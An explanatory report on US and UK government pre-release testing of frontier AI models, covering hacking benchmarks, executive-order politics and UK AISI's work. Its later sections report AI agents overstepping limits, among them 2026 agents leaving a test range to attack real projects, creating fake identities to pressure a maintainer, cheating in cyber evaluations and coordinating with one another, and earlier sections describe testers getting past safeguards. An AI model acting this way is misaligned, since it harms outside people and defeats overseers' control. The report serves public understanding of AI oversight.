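The testers compared each model with models that were already public. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three and the upgraded Claude. If a new model is no better at hacking than models that have been public for months, releasing it probably adds little hacking risk.

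In the hacking tests, a model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. It had ten attempts at each challenge and passed if one succeeded, since a real attacker can also try again. CAISI used 40 challenges from public competitions. UK AISI used 47, including 32 that experts had written privately, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data.

The table gives the main scores from the institutes' two public summaries, the one on o1 and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models.

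| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking at "apprentice" level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

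For improving machine-learning models, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had achieved. An apprentice was someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

The clearest advance was o1's score on the public hacking challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others did. But none of the five models solved a challenge that had taken the first successful human team longer than 75 minutes.

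Many of the other differences are too small to mean much. UK AISI had only 14 apprentice-level challenges when it tested Claude, so Claude's lead there is about one challenge. UK AISI scored the same Claude model at 36% in November and 46% in December, when it counted 13 challenges at that level. o1's score is also uncertain, because the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46% in its opening list and 36% in its results.

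In biology, CAISI asked the models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work and compared their answers with those of human experts. Claude did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, laboratory procedures and reading figures, and about as well on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools for handling them. o1 generally scored about the same as the best comparison models. The questions covered ordinary research, not weapons, so they measured only part of what someone would need to do harm. UK AISI kept its own biology findings secret.

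The institutes tested safeguards only for Claude. CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. UK AISI also tried private ones and found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards. NIST pointed out that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that a developer may have further protections. It did not report any changes by Anthropic in response.

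The testers had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate the models' capabilities. The version of o1 they received was also poor at using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. UK AISI said it could not establish the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

Newer systems are harder to test because they can carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, explained in Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an AI agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Government experts read the model's full records in the o1 hacking tests, but that takes far more work than automatic scoring.

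### Weaknesses found and repaired in 2025

The 2024 reports describe what testers measured but not how companies responded. OpenAI and Anthropic provided better evidence of their responses on 12 September 2025, when each described fixes that resulted from government testing.

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user, and tested it again after its release in July. CAISI found two previously unknown security weaknesses that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites.

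CAISI at first thought the weaknesses were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. Its team then combined the weaknesses with a method of misleading the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Anthropic reported that testers from CAISI and UK AISI found several ways past the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from misuse, some before release and some after. Some methods disguised requests so that the filters did not recognise them, and another used a false claim about human review. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and improved its filters against others. One attack exposed such a general problem that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single method. Anthropic did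 not say how long the repairs took or which institute found which weakness.

These repairs are strong evidence that government testing can change a company's product. CAISI confirmed in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that its work had led to "concrete security improvements", but it referred readers to the companies for the details. However, the companies chose which cases to describe, and CAISI did not publish new tests of the repaired systems.

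The two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent were also discovered after its public release. Early access had taught CAISI's team how the product worked, but finding the attack took longer. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with testers could achieve more than a single evaluation before release. Agreements that also cover released models are therefore more useful than ones that end at launch.

Neither company described a case in which CAISI's findings led it to postpone or cancel a release. Delaying a profitable model is harder for a company than repairing a security flaw, because a delay costs revenue and gives rivals time to catch up, while a repair protects customers and may take only a day. There is good evidence that CAISI helps developers fix problems they would want to fix anyway once they knew about them, but much weaker evidence that it can get them to make changes they have commercial reasons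 to resist.

### Money, directors and publication

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That budget has to pay for testing models from five of the world's richest developers and the other work Lutnick assigned in 2025.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the post after four days, according to Axios. The White House asked him to resign when it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The government may have had a fair worry about a tester judging his former employer, but when it appointed him it already knew where he had worked, or could easily have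 found out.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns that month and resigned in July. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

CAISI stopped publishing reports in June after Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told it to do so while the government carried out a new executive order on cyber-capable models, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order gave the National Security Agency a separate role in judging such models. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the Google, Microsoft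 and xAI agreements. CAISI continued to test models and share results inside the government.

Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. In 2024, CAISI published scores and general findings, while UK AISI withheld the biology results it considered too sensitive. Officials could have continued to decide case by case what to publish. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and AP reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

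Some of the companies that CAISI tests have defended it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, and discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power. One likely reason is that companies prefer a civilian partner to security agencies, which might be more willing to slow a release. David Sacks, then advising the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process could hold back innovation no matter who ran it.

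CAISI has supporters in Congress too. In a June 2026 letter about CAISI, Republican senator Budd (2026) cited its published evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and argued that the ability to evaluate frontier AI would only become more important. Representative Jay Obernolte, also a Republican, wants a law to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. The law would stop a future commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI, but would not by itself give it more money or restart publication.

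### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the change.

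In November two former government officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will make decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons more political, and that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Supporters think closeness to the president could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

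The critics are right that CAISI's independence is at risk, although CAISI had little of it to begin with. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and the White House had already forced out a director and stopped publication before either report appeared. A direct reporting line could still make interference easier, because testers would deliver unwelcome findings straight to the people politically accountable for them.

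Supporters also argue, reasonably, that CAISI had too little influence under the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times reported that a national-security memo published by the White House in June mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. If CAISI's staff now brief the people who make AI policy, their findings may be harder to ignore. There is no sign so far of the extra money.

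Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told Independent en Español that the government should explain and justify its AI safety decisions to the public. If CAISI published its findings again, outsiders could compare them with what each company released and see whether the White House had changed the findings.

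## The 2026 executive order on early access to cyber-capable models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary system for the government to examine models with advanced hacking abilities before other outsiders get them. CAISI was already testing such models under its own agreements. The order gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. Before the new system was ready, officials ordered one developer to restrict its newest models and asked another to limit a launch. Critics have since argued that the system is not voluntary in practice.

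### Project Glasswing

The order was largely a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break into computers. The model had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and it could often write the code to exploit them.

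The same ability helps defenders, who can repair a flaw if they find it first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme to give them a head start. Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. That brought the total to roughly 200.

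By 22 May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in the top two severity ratings, "high" and "critical". Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had repaired. It gave fuller figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model reported and rated as serious | 6,202 |
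| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the reported flaws, partly because many reports were recent and a fix took two weeks on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

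In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not support with details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But until it publishes more, outsiders have to take the figure of 10,000 largely on trust.

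Anthropic has limited access to its strongest hacking models. It released Mythos 5.1 in September only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger programme for security professionals.

Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials but ran the programme itself, so a private company was deciding which banks and hospitals could protect themselves first. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

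### How 90 days became 30

Since at least the spring, officials had been considering pre-release checks on models. They briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early draft would have made the checks mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft would have given the government 90 days with each model.

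Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it. He said he did not want to do anything that could impede the US lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Media reports say the investor David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, persuaded him to wait. Sacks dropped his opposition once the early access period was cut to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

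The shorter period is easier on developers, since three months is a long time to hold back a model while rivals release theirs. But it gives testers less time to find weaknesses and agree with the developer on fixes. The Brennan Center doubts that 30 days is enough. CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent supports that doubt, because its team had early access but found the most serious attack only after release.

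### What the order provides

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies until 1 August to build two things. The first is a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects important networks.

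The other is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the developer's secrets. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

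If a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 September, government testers could get it as early as 2 August. This period of up to 30 days ends when the banks get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no minimum wait between the release to the banks and the public release.

The final part of the section specifies that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule in the order.

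The order does not set criteria for choosing trusted partners or say what happens if testers are still worried on day 30. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the system will have gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

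### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm they are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

For example, two developers' models might find the same flaw in a free encryption program. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the program would receive two long reports, perhaps along with dozens about harmless bugs. A clearinghouse could merge the two reports into one and put it ahead of less urgent ones.

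This is a sensible response to what Glasswing's partners found, since people now discover flaws faster than they can repair them. But the order provides no new money. It directs budget officials to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, although detection is no longer the main difficulty. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal 2027 funds for the clearinghouse, and warns that a federal store of sensitive information about flaws and models could itself attract hackers. CISA, one of the agencies responsible, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

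### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

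The department acted under its power to control exports of sensitive technology, not under Executive Order 14409. Its letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

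Anthropic thought the reaction excessive. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including older and weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

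On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both versions. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to watch for security problems and fix them, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials when it detected malicious use. It also promised to expand officials' early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, provide computing power for government research, and take part in the clearinghouse.

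Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). According to anonymous sources, officials had feared that a group linked to China might use the weakness to reach Mythos. The Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic at the time, and the administration's allies denied that the dispute played a part.

The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but this did not prevent a shutdown three days after the launch. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

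### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials had then asked it to start with a limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards a full release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a full release.

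The government therefore delayed the broad release of a commercial model by at least twelve days. OpenAI is a credible source on the delay, since a company gains little by announcing that it changed a launch under official pressure. There is no comparable public evidence that CAISI's findings have ever delayed a release.

The basis for the decision is much less clear. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, while PYMNTS reported that the administration had approved them. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the approvals as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials for failing to hire experts in advance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published the commentary *What Should Be Done* (2026) the day GPT-5.6 launched. It doubted that even the administration knew what a company would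 have to do to get a powerful model cleared.

### The unpublished framework

The framework might have answered that question. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would discuss it at a meeting the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to test advanced American models for hacking ability, which the June order had already made clear.

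CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that it was still unreleased, and asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which tests American models before release.

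If the benchmark tests were public, a hostile state could work out which attacks American officials know how to detect, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Officials could still publish other parts of the framework, such as how a developer applies, how long each step takes and who makes the decisions, without revealing any test questions. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing a measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

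### Whether it amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system through a combination of steps, without calling it one. It says officials now set the standard a model must meet, influence who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. Developers can refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached much the same conclusion.

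Both worry about arbitrary decisions as well as delay. The Center imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners as a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. Neither offers evidence that this has happened, although outsiders could not easily find out if it had.

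The administration answers by pointing to the order's clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, partly supports this answer. The order invokes no statute that would allow a permit system, and the journal expects courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one without such a law.

However, the clause covers only what its own section of the order authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable 5 ten days after the signing without contradicting the order's text.

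"Licensing" is still too strong a word for the law, because a developer does not need permission to release a model. But it is a fair description of what OpenAI experienced in June, when it waited for official approval before a broad launch. The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases are good evidence that officials can pressure developers, but both came before the framework was finished, so they provide little evidence of how it works. A clear procedure with deadlines could make such pressure more predictable, if developers and Congress could read it.

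### Who checks the NSA

Some people who accept a secret benchmark still object to the NSA's role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the benchmark measures the wrong skills, no outsider has the access and expertise to notice. Three departments build the benchmark together, but the NSA director makes the final decision.

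Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes that the order does not require officials to give Congress even an unclassified summary. It also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some of a developer's engineers may be unable to learn how their model scored because they lack security clearance.

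The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres work for government agencies under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and staff who understand hacking. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

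An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days. The centres are also more independent of the developers than of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could catch a technical mistake but might be slower to challenge a decision their sponsor wanted.

The second half of the proposal would be easier to carry out. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, based on the work an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small water company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could point to any rule officials had failed to follow.

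## The UK AI Security Institute's work with developers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests new models for the British government. Like CAISI, it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has a much larger budget than CAISI and has kept publishing its results. But most of the developers it works with are American, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of them to hold back their new models.

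### How the institute gets access

UK AISI relies on memoranda of understanding. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, from the former Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the institute "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's frontier models for 36 months. It is voluntary and not legally binding. The institute also works with Anthropic, OpenAI and, since May 2026, Microsoft. AI minister Kanishka Narayan claimed in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

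UK AISI can test some models without an agreement with the developer, because their weights are public. In July 2026 it and CAISI jointly tested one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, and AISI reported that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

The institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's (2026) statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Government funding is £360 million, or about $480 million, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. That is probably a total for several years, since AP's comparison with CAISI implies a budget of around $80 million a year.

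Developers get their safeguards tested by skilled attackers who also have expertise in intelligence and weapons science. OpenAI has said it values governments' expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement. Companies may also want the government's goodwill. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* describes a July 2025 memorandum that covered the institute's work and came with plans for AI tools in public services and possible investment in data-centre zones. The British government is therefore seeking deals with some of the companies it tests, which gives it some influence over them but also a reason not to annoy them.

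These agreements have not always given UK AISI access to models before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting UK AISI test it first, although American testers had access. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that a senior US official told Politico this was the policy for every new frontier model. The policy can't have been applied consistently, because UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

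On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute had regained access, and its staff were soon testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain had regained access by lobbying Washington, and could not have insisted on it under a voluntary memorandum.

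### One round of safeguard testing

A round of testing starts with the testers trying to get past a model's safeguards. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused at first, but they kept trying, using their own software, and eventually got a recipe. After a successful attack, the testers tell the developer what worked. According to Xander Davies, who leads the team, the developer tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The testers can then attack the repaired version.

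The second attack matters because a developer can block the exact prompts it was shown without blocking close variations. Developers also repeat old attacks themselves. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that it resisted jailbreaks found in earlier testing. These checks help prevent known weaknesses from returning but are less useful against new ones.

Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in spring 2026. In 2024 the institute had reported "routinely" getting past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, but did not say how long it took. The two results suggest that getting past safeguards has become harder, but they do not show by how much, because they involve different companies' models and the testers have also improved. In February 2026 the testers published an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems, so the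 hours needed could fall even if a developer's safeguards stayed the same.

Six hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but not for a well-funded group. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, and developers have released those models anyway. Its safeguard testing has led to repairs, as Anthropic described in 2025, but there is no public evidence that the testing has stopped a launch.

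### Simulated attacks on networks

UK AISI has 95 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each tests a separate skill. A real intruder has to combine many, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to take over by itself.

One cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimates human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

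A newer version of Mythos finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the rise by itself is weak evidence of improvement. Its success on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, is stronger evidence. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes both results.

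The institute then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The earlier ranges had routes in that the designers had planted, but this one did not. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It published the results on 1 December:

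| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run that an unrelated fault cut short. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

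These scores do not mean that the models could break into any company, because the institute had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A set-up error also let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real ones. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the exercise was not trivial.

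Nobody has shown that any of these results changed a release decision. Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview six days before the institute published its findings. The company may have heard them earlier, but its own findings were reason enough. The Zero Energy results had a clearer effect on official advice. The NCSC used them to urge organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take offline any systems they cannot patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

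### The institute's own failure in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of the institute's tests attacked real people and organisations. Staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. They gave the agents live internet access to download tools and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents acted outside the simulation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

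In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

This continued from 25 to 28 July, when the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

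Some agents had wrongly concluded from a faulty prompt that they could not solve the challenge within the rules. Other agents misbehaved with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not explain everything. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed which networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

The institute had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. It later conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider that judgement.

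The institute handled the aftermath well. It published an account within about a week, told the people affected, and planned an outside review by METR. It also promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. Still, a government tester can cause the harm it is looking for, particularly when it removes a model's safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra attacks a simulated internet

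The institute's next major study of such behaviour used a simulation, so no agent could reach a real person. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, testers gave it a security exercise and checked whether it attacked software outside the exercise's scope. They had again turned off the filters against hacking.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers, much as Mythos 5 had done in July. Astra sometimes asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and took that as approval. When the testers rewrote the instructions to make the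 limits explicit, it still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

The main doubt about the study is whether Astra detected signs that its environment was simulated. A model that detects such signs may behave better or worse than it would with real targets. The institute concluded only that similar behaviour outside a simulation was possible, and noted that OpenAI's normal safeguards are meant to block it.

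OpenAI reported a much more favourable result from its own tests, in which Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the launch announcement left out independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks, although OpenAI included them in a longer technical document. The two sets of tests may have measured different situations, which is a good argument for outside testing, since a developer's tests can miss what another team's tests find.

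OpenAI therefore knew about this behaviour when it released the model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes adding stronger protections against unauthorised actions before the launch, but nobody has shown that the institute's finding prompted these protections or delayed the release. The institute published its report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch.

### The international network

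Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and other countries have set up similar institutes. Several work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue drawing up good practice for tests. Britain also signed an agreement with Australia in May to share information about frontier models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. It issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

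In July 2025 the institutes reported on a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An agent that handles someone's email, for example, might give a bank password to a stranger who asks convincingly. The test was meant to improve methods for testing agents, not to decide whether a particular model should be released. Institutes that test the same model differently can reach different conclusions, so it is worth improving these methods together.

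The network does not give its members a right to see models. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. No other institute outside the United States could therefore have tested it in Britain's place.

### Whether Parliament should give the institute legal powers

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to pass a law covering developers of the most powerful AI models. In June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that the government had planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit models to UK AISI, but had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. No such bill had appeared by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an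 AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

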